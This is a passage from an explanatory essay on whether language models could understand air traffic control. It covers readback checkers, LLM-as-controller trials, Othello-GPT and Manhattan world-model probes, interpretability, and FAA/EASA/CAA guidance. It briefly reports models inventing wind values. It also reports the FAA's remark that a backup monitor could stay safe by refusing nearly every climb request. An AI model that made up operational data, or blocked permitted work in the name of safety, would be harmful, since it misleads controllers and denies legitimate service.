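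HAAWAII, the European project that Jameel and Helmke describe, tested its readback checker on real recordings. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, the checker detected over 66 per cent of readback errors, with a false alarm rate below 50 per cent. Five air traffic controllers took part in the exercises, which were offline, so nobody was relying on the alerts to keep aircraft apart.

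Speed also matters, because an alert is most useful before the aircraft has moved. Deng and colleagues put the average delay between the readback and the aircraft's response at 4.7 seconds. A smaller version of SCOPE took 3.2 seconds per exchange on average and was right 88 per cent of the time. That would leave the controller a second or two to speak, but the 3.2 seconds doesn't include the time needed to transcribe the pilot's speech.

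### Sounding like a controller

Deciding what to say is harder than checking what someone else has said. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models as controllers. They transcribed the radio exchanges from a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay in a Cessna, a small propeller aircraft. They gave each model the pilot's real transmissions one at a time, had it reply, and compared its replies with the real controller's.

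The instructions ranged from a bare request to act as a controller to a long list of rules. In some runs, the model also received the full transcript of a different flight as an example. As each conversation went on, the history given to the model included either its own earlier replies or the real controller's. Three runs of every combination produced 19,440 replies in total.

Another language model, GPT-5.5, marked 4,500 of the replies on a five-point scale. It gave each reply separate marks for correctness of the instruction, safety, standard wording, use of callsigns, brevity and not making things up, plus an overall mark. The researchers chose the replies that most resembled the real controller's, so the scores show the models at their best. The average was about 4.1 for both use of callsigns and brevity, but only about 2.1 for correctness. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, got 4.24 for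 use of callsigns and 2.86 for correctness.

A human expert scored 180 of the same replies more generously, giving an average of 3.79 for correctness where GPT-5.5 had given 2.89. The expert agreed that correctness was the weakest point, but this is less reassuring because there was only one expert, who could see GPT-5.5's scores while marking. Still, both found replies that sounded like a controller's but gave the wrong instruction, which is dangerous if pilots take fluency as a sign of competence.

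In some of the failures, the models' replies had little to do with the flight. When given the longest list of rules, models tended to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed a real instruction. Each "Roger" became part of the conversation and made another more likely. In one run, a model said it three times in a row and never told the pilot to contact the next controller. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controller's, it gave the right instruction.

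The real replies caused a different problem. They contained winds and altimeter settings, and models that saw them began adding such details to their own replies, with made-up values. Bender and Koller's octopus did something similar when it praised a coconut catapult it had never seen. Similarly, the example flight made the wording of most models' replies more like a controller's without clearly making the replies more correct.

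The models had no radar, no live weather and no information about other traffic beyond what came up in the conversation. A human controller working from the pilot's words alone would also have to guess the wind, so this result does not show that the models lacked a grasp of meaning that a person would have had. Ghazanfari and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and argue that further progress depends more on connecting models to live information than on writing better instructions. Until then, they recommend keeping language models out of the control loop.

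### Radio calls and flight paths

Researchers at Georgia Tech built a system that uses pilots' radio calls to help predict where the aircraft will go. The calls cut its average prediction error from nearly a kilometre to about 400 metres.

It makes sense that words help, because a radar track shows only where an aircraft has been, and two aircraft with identical tracks may be about to do different things. If one pilot announces a left turn, the announcement rules out most of the paths the track would allow, before the aircraft begins to bank. A system that uses the announcement has to connect "left" with a direction in the sky, and anyone can check that connection by watching where the aircraft goes.

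This is a modest form of grounding. The system's predictions can be tested against what an aircraft actually does, whereas the octopus could test its guesses about words only against more words. Miracchi Titus would probably reply, as she did about programs that draw pictures from captions, that the system has only learned more statistics. That may be so, but these statistics relate words to the things they are about, and the octopus had no statistics of that kind. They cover only a narrow part of the language, though, since a system could predict turns very well from radio calls without using the word "fuel".

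### In use, on trial, and missing

Software already transcribes recordings of radio speech and lets people search them, and developers are testing automated pilots that answer controllers by radio. SESAR says that HAAWAII's technology can highlight an aircraft's callsign on the controller's screen while the pilot is still speaking, and can save controllers from typing in commands they have just spoken. Ghazanfari and colleagues suggest that language models could draft routine transmissions for a person to approve, play a part in training simulators, or screen recordings for problems.

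In all of these jobs but one, a person can catch the machine's mistake before it affects an aircraft, or the mistake affects only a recording or a simulation. The exception is the job of the automated pilots, which have to act on what they hear. None of the language models in the 2026 studies issued a clearance to a real flight.

The studies also provide little evidence of how these systems would handle a call like the first officer's on Flight 52. Falzon had warned that controllers return to ordinary language when a situation is so unusual that no standard phrase fits it, and that his programs would then have to be replaced with something more elaborate. Language models are more elaborate, but the studies have mostly tested them on routine traffic.

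Chang and colleagues' scheme has nine types of action, and none of them is an emergency. If a crew waiting to take off reported smoke in the cabin, the nearest categories would be "inform" and "unknown", which the scheme rates as low risk. The only critical item in an "unknown" message is the callsign, so a machine that caught the callsign but missed the smoke would get full marks.

SCOPE does slightly better, because its classifier is designed to detect messages that don't fit its known classes. The "unknown" class in its tests contained exchanges such as requests for clarification and routine questions, which the system only had to recognise as not readbacks. A monitor that passed every such message to a person would at least not treat a report of smoke as a faulty readback, but it would also pass on many ordinary questions.

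The San Francisco study could not show how a model handles problems either. The pilot's lines were fixed in advance, so when a model gave a wrong instruction, the pilot neither objected nor asked what it meant. On a real frequency, a crew that couldn't accept a heading would say so, and the controller would have to reconsider. The pseudo-pilots at NATS's training college already respond this way to human trainees. One of them could read the first officer's calls from Flight 52 to a language model with a radar picture, and see whether the model asks how many minutes of fuel are left.

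## Looking inside trained models: an Othello board and a Manhattan street map

An examiner with a pseudo-pilot can try every awkward call anyone can think of, but the next real call may be one nobody tried. Researchers with access to a trained network can also look inside it for a record of the things its words are supposed to be about, and test whether its answers depend on that record.

### Reading an internal record, then changing it

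At each step of its calculation, a neural network produces long lists of numbers called activations. Suppose developers have trained a network to control air traffic, and an investigator wants to know whether it represents the level of Speedbird 123. The investigator collects activations from thousands of moments when the aircraft's level is known and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the level from them. If the probe also predicts the level correctly at moments not used in training, the activations contain that information in some form.

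A probe's success is only weak evidence that the machine uses the information. Since the call sign gives away the airline, a probe could probably read the airline from the activations too, even if it never affected a clearance. And if the activations hold only a list of past clearances, a powerful probe might learn to calculate the level from that list, although the machine never does.

The next step is therefore to change the activations and see how the machine's output changes, which researchers call an intervention. Suppose the machine is about to clear Speedbird 123 to climb from flight level 190 to flight level 210. The investigator alters the activations until the probe reads 230 instead of 190, then lets the machine continue. If the machine relies on that record, it should now say "descend". If it still says "climb", this clearance doesn't depend on what the probe found.

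### A board that nobody described to the model

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds each square.

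In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They gave it no information about the grid, the discs or their colours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games.

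In games it had not seen, the random-game version's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. The championship version's error rate was 5.17 per cent, and an untrained network's was 93 per cent. To check whether the model had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and retrained the model. The error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent.

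They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only multiplies the activations by weights and adds them up, got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong. A probe with one more layer of calculation got 1.7 per cent wrong in the random-game model. The same kind of probe got about 26 per cent wrong on an untrained network, so the probe alone could not explain the low error.

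For the intervention, the researchers altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, which changes the set of legal moves. They did this in 1,000 positions and compared the model's top choices with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. By that standard, the model averaged 2.68 errors per position with its original activations and 0.12 with the altered ones. In another 1,000 cases they created boards that no legal game could produce, so the model could not have memorised what to do on them, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

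The linear probe had failed because the researchers trained it to classify discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained a linear probe to report whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Its accuracy reached 99.6 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white. The model represents the board relative to whoever moves next. A probe may therefore fail only because it was trained on the wrong categories.

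The discovery also made the intervention much simpler:

x′ = x + αd.

Here *x* is the list of activations, *d* is the direction in which they shift when a square counts as "mine", and α sets the size of the push. Pushing the activations this way to change a disc's colour reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven other language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board and represented it in very similar ways.

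### A board made of local rules

Othello-GPT sometimes finds the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board, whereas a person following a game would update the board first. Nanda and colleagues found that from about halfway through a game, the model often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one in which its internal board was complete. They suggest that it takes shortcuts late in the game, when a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves. But changing the internal board still changed the model's moves in late positions, so it used the board as well.

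The model may work out its internal board using a large collection of narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron, found by earlier researchers, that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule covers only a small part of the board, whereas a programmer would write one rule for trapping discs and apply it everywhere.

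Singh and colleagues looked for simple rules that would predict when each neuron is active, and found rules that described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. To see whether the neurons mattered, they switched off those that respond to one particular pattern that makes a square legal. Outside the centre of the board, the model's probability for that square then fell to less than a hundredth of its previous value in 7.7 per cent of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the square legal. The model therefore uses the rules to some extent, but in most positions it did not depend on them.

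A world model, as defined here, is an internal representation of a situation that a system uses to produce its outputs. The interventions show that Othello-GPT has one, even though it relies on many local rules rather than the single neat procedure some people may expect. The more useful question is whether those rules produce the same board when different sequences of moves lead to the same position.

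### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised a test for this kind of consistency and tried it first on street directions. They took the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and calculated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained language models to predict the next direction. They trained one model on the shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after they had randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

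By the usual standards, all three models had learned the map. Nearly 100 per cent of the next turns they predicted were legal. When the first model gave directions for a new pair of places, it found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the activations in at least 91 per cent of cases.

The next-turn test is easier to pass than it looks. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

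The researchers' own measures treat the city as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a list of states with the moves allowed in each and the state each move leads to. A very small example is a street with four junctions, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. A car starts at junction 1 and can go east (E) or west (W), but not off either end.

The first measure, compression, checks whether the model treats routes that end at the same place as equivalent. The routes "E" and "E, E, W" both end at junction 2, so the car can make the same moves after either one. If the model allows "E, E" after the first route but not after the second, it has made a compression error.

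The second measure, distinction, checks whether the model tells different places apart. "E" ends at junction 2 and "E, E" ends at junction 3. The next-turn test cannot separate these junctions, since the car can go either way from both. But from junction 2 it can go east twice, and from junction 3 it can't. The researchers look for such differences, meaning the shortest continuations that are possible from one place and impossible from the other, and calculate

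precision = real differences among those the model makes ÷ all the differences the model makes,

recall = real differences the model makes ÷ all the real differences.

A program that always allowed both directions would have a recall of zero. For compression, the two routes end at the same place, so there are no real differences to find. The model therefore scores 1 for a pair if the researchers find no difference and 0 if they find any.

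Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models could handle detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. They ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT, replacing some of its moves with other legal moves. The table gives the results as percentages, and its last three columns show how many routes or games stayed legal to the end at three detour rates.

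| Model and training data | Compression | Distinction (recall) | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 10 | 20 | 99 | 69 | 8 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 5 | 24 | 96 | 52 | 3 |
| Taxi, random wanderings | 50 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Othello, championship games | 0 | 27 | 100 | 66 | 5 |
| Othello, random legal games | 98 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 97 |

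The five models perform almost identically without detours, but when there is a detour at one turn in ten, three of them almost always fail and the other two do nearly as well as before.

The scores depend partly on the probability threshold the researchers chose. A language model gives every continuation some probability, so they counted a turn as allowed only if the model gave it a probability above 1 per cent. Lowering the threshold to one in a million raises the shortest-route model's compression score from 10 to 70 per cent. But its recall on distinction is still only 29 per cent, so the choice of threshold does not explain away the poor result.

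The researchers also drew the street map that each model's directions implied, adding an imaginary street only when no real one fitted the route. The map in the main paper, which comes from the model trained on random wanderings, includes streets labelled north-west that run east and others that could exist only as flyovers. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors, the resulting map looked far more like Manhattan, so occasional slips do not explain the model's map.

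But this model handled detours best, still completing 74 per cent of its routes when the researchers forced three turns out of four. So a model can cope with many detours even when its directions imply a street map that could not exist. When the researchers chose origins and destinations differently from the training data, though, about 20 per cent of this model's routes were invalid.

### What a closed road reveals

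The first taxi model trained on routes averaging just under 40 turns. If each turn has a 1 per cent chance of a detour, about a third of such routes will include at least one, which is roughly the share of the model's routes that failed. This suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model give impossible directions, whereas a driver who knew the city would go round the block.

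The difference between the models probably comes from their training data. Shortest routes contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, while random routes cover almost all of the map by almost every path. The third taxi model was also about 17 times the size of the first and had about 30 times as many routes to learn from, so the comparison is not entirely fair. But the second was as large as the third and did no better than the first, so size alone cannot explain the difference. There is no such check for Othello, since the random games vastly outnumbered the championship ones.

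This matters for air traffic control because recordings of real controllers resemble the shortest routes. Good controllers keep traffic orderly, so a machine trained on their clearances would rarely encounter the situations that follow a bad clearance. If a thunderstorm closed a route or a crew turned the wrong way, the machine would have to continue from a position that was rare in its training data. Its performance in ordinary traffic might not predict what it would do then.

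A machine's internal picture of the traffic therefore matters even on the functional notion of understanding, not only the semantic one, because closed routes are among the situations that count on both. Two machines may perform equally well on an ordinary day and very differently on a bad one because they produce their answers in different ways. The models with potemkin understanding, which could explain a rhyme scheme and then fail to follow it, suggest that a machine can similarly do well on an exam and still fail to apply what the exam tested.

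Finding the difference may not require looking inside the model. Vafa and colleagues calculated their two measures from outputs alone, using the probabilities a model gave to many possible continuations, which a passenger could never observe. Only the probe used the model's activations. It identified the right intersection 91 per cent of the time in the model that could not handle detours and 99 per cent of the time in the one that could. Anyone who saw only the 91 per cent figure might have thought it good enough.

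Output tests of this kind need a complete list of the legal moves in every state, and Vafa and colleagues name this reliance on finite automata as their main limitation. We can write such a list for Othello or Manhattan's streets, but not for an airspace sector, with its weather and its crews. Interventions could be more useful there. If changing the recorded level of Speedbird 123 changes the machine's clearances correctly in thousands of varied situations, that is some reason to expect the machine to use the record properly in a situation nobody has tried.

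Looking inside a machine might also help catch errors while it is working. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tried to detect illegal moves from Othello-GPT's activations. Probes trained on examples of legal and illegal moves could separate the two accurately. The researchers also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves and instead compares how far the activations shift from move to move just before and just after a given point in the game. Given one legal and one illegal move, it picked out the illegal one about 68 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent in its best version, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Such an alarm would be far too unreliable for a control room, but unlike a list of forbidden clearances, it would not require anyone to think of the errors in advance.

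### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A detour changes the situation but not the task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could use what it had learned for a different task. Their main example comes from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to many other problems:

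F = Gm₁m₂ / r².

The force *F* between two bodies depends on their masses, *m*₁ and *m*₂, the distance *r* between them, and a constant, *G*. The researchers trained a language model on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little more, this time to predict the force on a planet.

If the model had been using something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the forces well, but it predicted them badly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its answers, they got a law of gravity that made no sense, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

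They describe a general version of this test, which they call an inductive bias probe. They invent a simple task in which the answer depends only on the state of the world, train the model on a few examples and see how it extends them to new cases. This doesn't require reading the model's activations, as an ordinary probe does. For Othello, they might assign 0 or 1 to each board at random. A model that relies on the state of the board should give the same answer for any two games that lead to the same board. The models they tested tended instead to group boards by which moves were legal next, so they treated boards with different discs but the same legal moves as similar. This does no harm in predicting the next move, but it would in a task that depended on the discs.

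Vafa and colleagues argue that ordinary probes cannot detect this problem. A probe may be able to read many different descriptions of the world from the same activations, and its success does not show which of them the model will use for a new task. They also found that models that scored higher on their test did better when developers adapted them to tasks that depended on the underlying state. An air traffic service might want to adapt a controlling machine to estimate how much fuel each aircraft would burn at its present level. If the machine had learned which clearances usually follow which, but little about heights, it might need to learn the new task almost from scratch.

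Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict a planet's position, and the orbit model's original training didn't require it to predict forces. Its failure to learn Newton's law therefore doesn't show that it learned nothing, but the failure is still a problem for anyone who wants to use the model for a new purpose.

The failure also seems to depend on how researchers set up the training. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that similar models can learn the Newtonian account if their design includes a few simple assumptions, such as that nearby points in space should have similar representations and that the recent past matters most. None of these assumptions involves gravity. How much of the past a model can use affects which account of the motion it learns. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence that models of this kind cannot find laws, though it still shows that accurate predictions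 do not prove that a model has found one.

### Three tiers of understanding in language models

Othello-GPT and the taxi models are tiny by current standards, and each covers only one subject. Large language models are trained on text about almost every subject, and nobody can write down the automaton behind the text they produce. Vafa and colleagues made an early attempt to apply the taxi study's measures to these models, using puzzles about who was sitting in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same seatings possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed (its compression score was 21 per cent). Much stronger models have since replaced those in the study.

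In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings from inside such models to distinguish three tiers of understanding. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected.

Their first tier is conceptual understanding, in which a single internal feature, a direction in the model's activations, responds to many descriptions of the same thing. In a machine that controls air traffic, "Speedbird 123" and "the British Airways jet in your two o'clock" would both activate the feature for that aircraft. The second tier is understanding the state of the world, in which the model links features into facts, such as that Speedbird 123 is at flight level 190 and climbing, and updates them. The third tier, principled understanding, requires a compact mechanism that replaces many separate facts, such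 as a general way to calculate whether any two aircraft will come too close.

In these terms, Othello-GPT reached the second tier for its board, and its local rules suggest that it only partly reached the third. The orbit model could predict positions without a principled understanding of gravity.

Beckmann and Queloz cite a phenomenon called grokking as evidence that a model can reach the third tier through training. Researchers noticed it when one of them accidentally left a model training over a holiday. For a long time, the model seemed only to memorise its examples. Then it suddenly began to get new cases right while measures of its internal complexity fell, as if a formula had replaced Block's table of stored answers.

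As an example of the first tier, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. The feature responded to pictures and to descriptions in several languages, and it responded most strongly when the input was about that bridge in particular. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model kept returning to the bridge whatever the topic, and it described itself as the bridge when asked about its physical form.

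This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence than the Othello interventions. Changing one disc on Othello-GPT's board produced the correct moves for the new board. Forcing the bridge feature far beyond its normal range produced nonsense about the bridge, which had no correct answer to compare it with.

Beckmann and Queloz think a single model can span more than one tier. It may use a compact mechanism for one question and a memorised phrase for the next. If so, "Does this model understand?" has no single answer, and an authority would need to know which mechanism produces the clearances. A model might work out conflicts properly between aircraft in level flight but rely on memorised phrases in an emergency, and sound equally confident in both cases.

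Keller and Eisenmann report in their July 2026 review that researchers have found individual neurons that respond to specific concepts, and circuits, or connected parts of a network, that carry out reasoning in several steps. Intermediate results can appear inside the model before it reaches an answer. But they say the methods used to find these neurons and circuits are still far from explaining everything language models do. Finding a sensible circuit for one task tells researchers little about how the model does other tasks.

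Their review includes a language example of the same kind of failure as the taxi detours. In a test of whether a model can track what other people believe, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what the person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 passed this test, but when the bag was transparent, it often still answered that the person expected chocolate. Later researchers found that models made far fewer of these errors if the text spelled out what a transparent bag lets a person see. The ordinary test could not have revealed this weakness, which was apparently much more in the model's picture of the scene than in its handling of beliefs.

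### Can an internal map match the world without being about it?

Someone who holds the semantic notion can accept all these findings and still object that a pattern can match something without representing it. Putnam's ant left a track that looked like Churchill, but it had not drawn him. In Beckmann and Queloz's more technical version of the objection, any model that predicts sequences well has to use internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the sequences, so finding such a variable is expected and does not show that the variable is about anything.

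Othello-GPT is a clear example of this worry. A computer program generated the random games it was trained on, so no player ever placed a disc on a board. The model's activations may be about an abstract board, or about the program's record of one. They may also be about nothing, with only the researchers who read the probe treating them as a board.

Beckmann and Queloz describe two replies. The first is that a feature represents something if it helps cause the model's behaviour towards that thing, and if that role explains why the model succeeds. The Othello interventions are good evidence that both conditions hold. The ant's track doesn't meet them, because the ant did nothing with it.

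The second reply relies on the model's training history. Training keeps the internal states that improve a model's predictions, much as natural selection keeps organs that help an animal survive. A state can thus acquire the function of representing a particular thing, so activating it for something else counts as a mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière have argued along these lines that language models' states can represent the world correctly or incorrectly.

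These replies will satisfy people who think that anything that functions as a representation is one, but not people who think that grounding requires senses or an intention to communicate. An intervention changes what the model does, but it cannot reveal either of those. Both sides can accept the activations as evidence and interpret them differently.

The objection also matters in practice for a machine that directs aircraft. Controllers' screens show the height reported by an aircraft's transponder, which can be wrong if the transponder is faulty. In ordinary traffic the reported and actual heights agree, so a probe that reads "flight level 190" from the machine's activations doesn't show whether the machine is tracking the aircraft or only the report. Testers could find out in a simulator by making the transponder report flight level 190 while the crew radios that it is at 210, then checking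 which level the machine uses in its next clearance.

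## What aviation regulators require instead of understanding

An aviation authority could find out which height a machine acts on by testing it in a simulator with a faulty transponder. The authority would have less use for a verdict on whether the machine's activations are really about the aircraft. The American, European and British regulators all published guidance on AI in 2024, and none of them made approval depend on whether a machine means anything by its words. But they ask for more than good test results, and much of what they ask for concerns what people must know about the machine.

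### "Treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human"

The FAA adopted this principle in its July 2024 roadmap, under the heading "Avoid Personification". One of its two reasons is that talking about AI as if it were a person makes it unclear who is responsible. When automation takes over a person's job, responsibility moves from the operator to the designer, who has to specify which duties remain with people and which requirements the system must meet. In the FAA's view, accountability lies with the people who design and maintain the software, unless the law places it elsewhere, and never with the software itself. Calling the software a "copilot" wrongly suggests that it could be accountable.

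The second reason is that pilots need to know how their equipment fails. Someone who thinks of a system as a colleague may expect it to fail as a colleague would, perhaps by hesitating or asking for help. The FAA warns that automation fails in notably different ways than people do, even when it normally does what a person would do.

This vocabulary is hard to avoid, even for the FAA. The same roadmap lists "a perception tool to understand the surrounding workspace" among the likely uses of AI.

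The FAA's existing rules for aircraft equipment require a system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. The FAA applied these rules when software first came into aircraft, and expects them to work for AI that has finished learning before it enters service. Under such rules, TCAS must help prevent collisions, whether or not it knows what a collision is. The FAA's AI roadmap covers aircraft and related systems in flight, so it would not by itself determine whether a machine may direct traffic from the ground.

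The roadmap scheduled draft policies for late 2024 and position papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026, but set no date for formal advisory circulars. In September 2025 the FAA applied the principle to all kinds of automation. Its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) advises against words such as "teaming" and "assistant" because they can mislead people about what a system can do. It also sorts automated tasks, rather than whole aircraft, into four categories.

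| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot supervise it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, but perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

Automation in the last category must reliably recognise the right thing to do, and do it, in all possible operating conditions, because nobody can step in. This is close to the strictest form of the functional notion of understanding. The FAA also observes that aircraft occasionally meet conditions that neither the designer nor the operator foresaw, and that pilots have traditionally dealt with them. The pilot may be unable to do so if a task is autonomous. The framework lists this as a challenge but does not propose a test for it.

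### Why good performance is not enough

Conventional safety assurance assumes that a designer can explain every part of a design. Engineers start with what the aircraft must do, then derive requirements for each system, and then for each piece of software. At each step they explain why meeting the lower-level requirement helps to meet the higher-level one.

Suppose the requirement is to warn a controller when a pilot reads back the wrong level. An engineer derives a narrower requirement from this, to compare the level in the clearance with the level in the readback, and then writes a few lines of code that compare the two numbers. An inspector can ask which requirement a given line serves, or which lines meet a given requirement.

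A trained neural network breaks this chain. The top requirement is the same, but below it there may be thousands of weights that do basic arithmetic, and nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement. The FAA adds that engineers normally list the ways a component could fail and work out the effects of each, but with a learned system they may be unable to identify the odd behaviour to list.

The FAA has not settled on a replacement. It is exploring an approach with NASA based on evidence of three properties, which it calls intent, correctness and innocuity. For the readback checker, intent means that the designers have correctly described what controllers need. Correctness means that the checker does what they described. Innocuity means, roughly, that anything else it does is harmless. The FAA thinks innocuity is the hardest to show for AI, which is understandable, since tests usually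 check what a system is supposed to do.

Another idea is to have a simpler program monitor the learned one and take over if the learned program's output crosses a limit. Hand-written rules might block any clearance that would bring two aircraft within five miles and 1,000 feet of each other. The FAA asks why the backup isn't the main system if it can guarantee safety. One possible answer is that a program can keep aircraft apart by refusing nearly every request to climb, which would be safe but would not move much traffic.

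The FAA also distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning during service. Engineers can assess a fixed system once and reassess each new version. A system that keeps learning could become less safe after approval, and the FAA treats assuring the safety of such systems as a research problem.

### Limits, data, explanations and monitoring

EASA has published the most detailed list of what might take the place of understanding. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, is guidance and not yet law. The paper's central idea is "learning assurance", meaning evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the system performs well enough on data it has not seen and copes with disturbances.

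Developers first have to define the conditions in which the system will work. EASA calls the detailed version for the learned component an operational design domain. For a machine that controls a sector of airspace, it might state how many aircraft can be present, how strong the wind can be and how often the radar may miss a return. Developers then have to show that their training data are correct and represent the whole domain. If such a description for the Manhattan taxi models had listed wrong turns, a collection of shortest routes would clearly have been incomplete.

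The description is hard to write. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method for defining these domains because EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to do it. Emergencies are one difficulty, since a domain must either exclude them or include situations that nobody can fully list.

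EASA also requires explainability, which it defines as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, at the right time, on how a system produces its results. Engineers and accident investigators need a detailed account of how the system works internally, while controllers need a reason that fits the traffic and that they can absorb in a few seconds. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* makes the same distinction and suggests that these groups may need entirely different methods.

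In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has raised the possibility of refusing to approve high-risk systems that people cannot explain well enough. The CAA's *Building Trust in AI* (2024) applies five broad principles to automated air traffic management. The system should put separation between aircraft ahead of traffic volume, record its calculations and instructions, and let a person supervise it. It should not let one airline monopolise the airspace, and users should be able to dispute its decisions. These principles do not set out an approval procedure, and according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent*, the UK has no established route for approving an agent that learned by trial and error, even as an adviser to controllers.

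Scrutiny continues after approval. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking how an operator will detect falling performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after a system enters service. In an example from the British case study, a radar feed might freeze or a flight plan might go out of date, and the agent would keep making recommendations with no obvious sign that they had become unreliable.

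These requirements all concern people's understanding of the machine. Searle's clerk could meet most of them, speed aside, if her rule book were clear enough. Inspectors could read it, trace each clearance to a rule and state the conditions the rules cover, even though she would still not know what an aeroplane is.

### What EASA asks of machines that talk

EASA comes closest to asking for understanding when it discusses speech. If a system uses ordinary spoken language, EASA wants it to identify and acknowledge the user's intention. The system should also notice signs that the user may have misunderstood a reply, such as repeated requests or an action that does not fit the message, and then rephrase, explain or ask a question. These objectives concern the system's own users, but the same ability would have been useful to the controllers talking to Avianca Flight 52.

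Under another objective, a system in an abnormal situation should find out what has gone wrong. EASA gives the example of a machine that issues clearances by voice, which should be able to work out that its transmitter has failed and that no aircraft is hearing it. Someone who holds the functional notion could use these objectives to help define understanding for the job. EASA does not claim that a machine that met them would grasp what its words mean, and it concedes that current technology may not be ready for some of its objectives.

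EASA calls its second level of AI "human-AI teaming", using one of the words the FAA wants people to avoid. At the first level, the system assists and the person acts. At the second, the system may act automatically while a person oversees it and can override it. At the third, it has full authority, and a person monitors it remotely or not at all. But EASA is careful about one term, as the FAA would be. It explains in a note that AI systems have "situation representation", not situation awareness, and that the paper uses the phrase "shared situation awareness" only for ease of reading.

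EASA has begun turning the guidance into law. On 10 November 2025 it published a rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal responds to the part of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act that covers high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment and that the proposal was the first of two stages. The second proposal was due in 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), but EASA's September 2026 list of its recent work does not include it.

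In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment. It covers agents that learn by trial and error, and operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

### SMART and the German digital controller

In 2026 the US government chose a tool that leaves the decisions to people. *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, a public radio report from KUNR, describes the $875 million system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), which the Boston company Air Space Intelligence is building for the FAA. SMART uses more than 200 sources of data, including weather, congestion and runway closures, to recommend routes and schedules to traffic managers, who oversee the flow of flights across the whole airspace. Controllers still keep individual aircraft apart.

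The company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said the project was not about automating air traffic control and that "the machine never makes a decision". The FAA plans to start with three major airports around Washington. Don Beyer, a congressman whose district includes one of them, said the agency should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system. Dave Riley, a former FAA controller, called SMART a step in the right direction but thought the FAA was overstating its effect on passengers. He pointed out that it would not fix the staff shortage that forces many controllers to work overtime.

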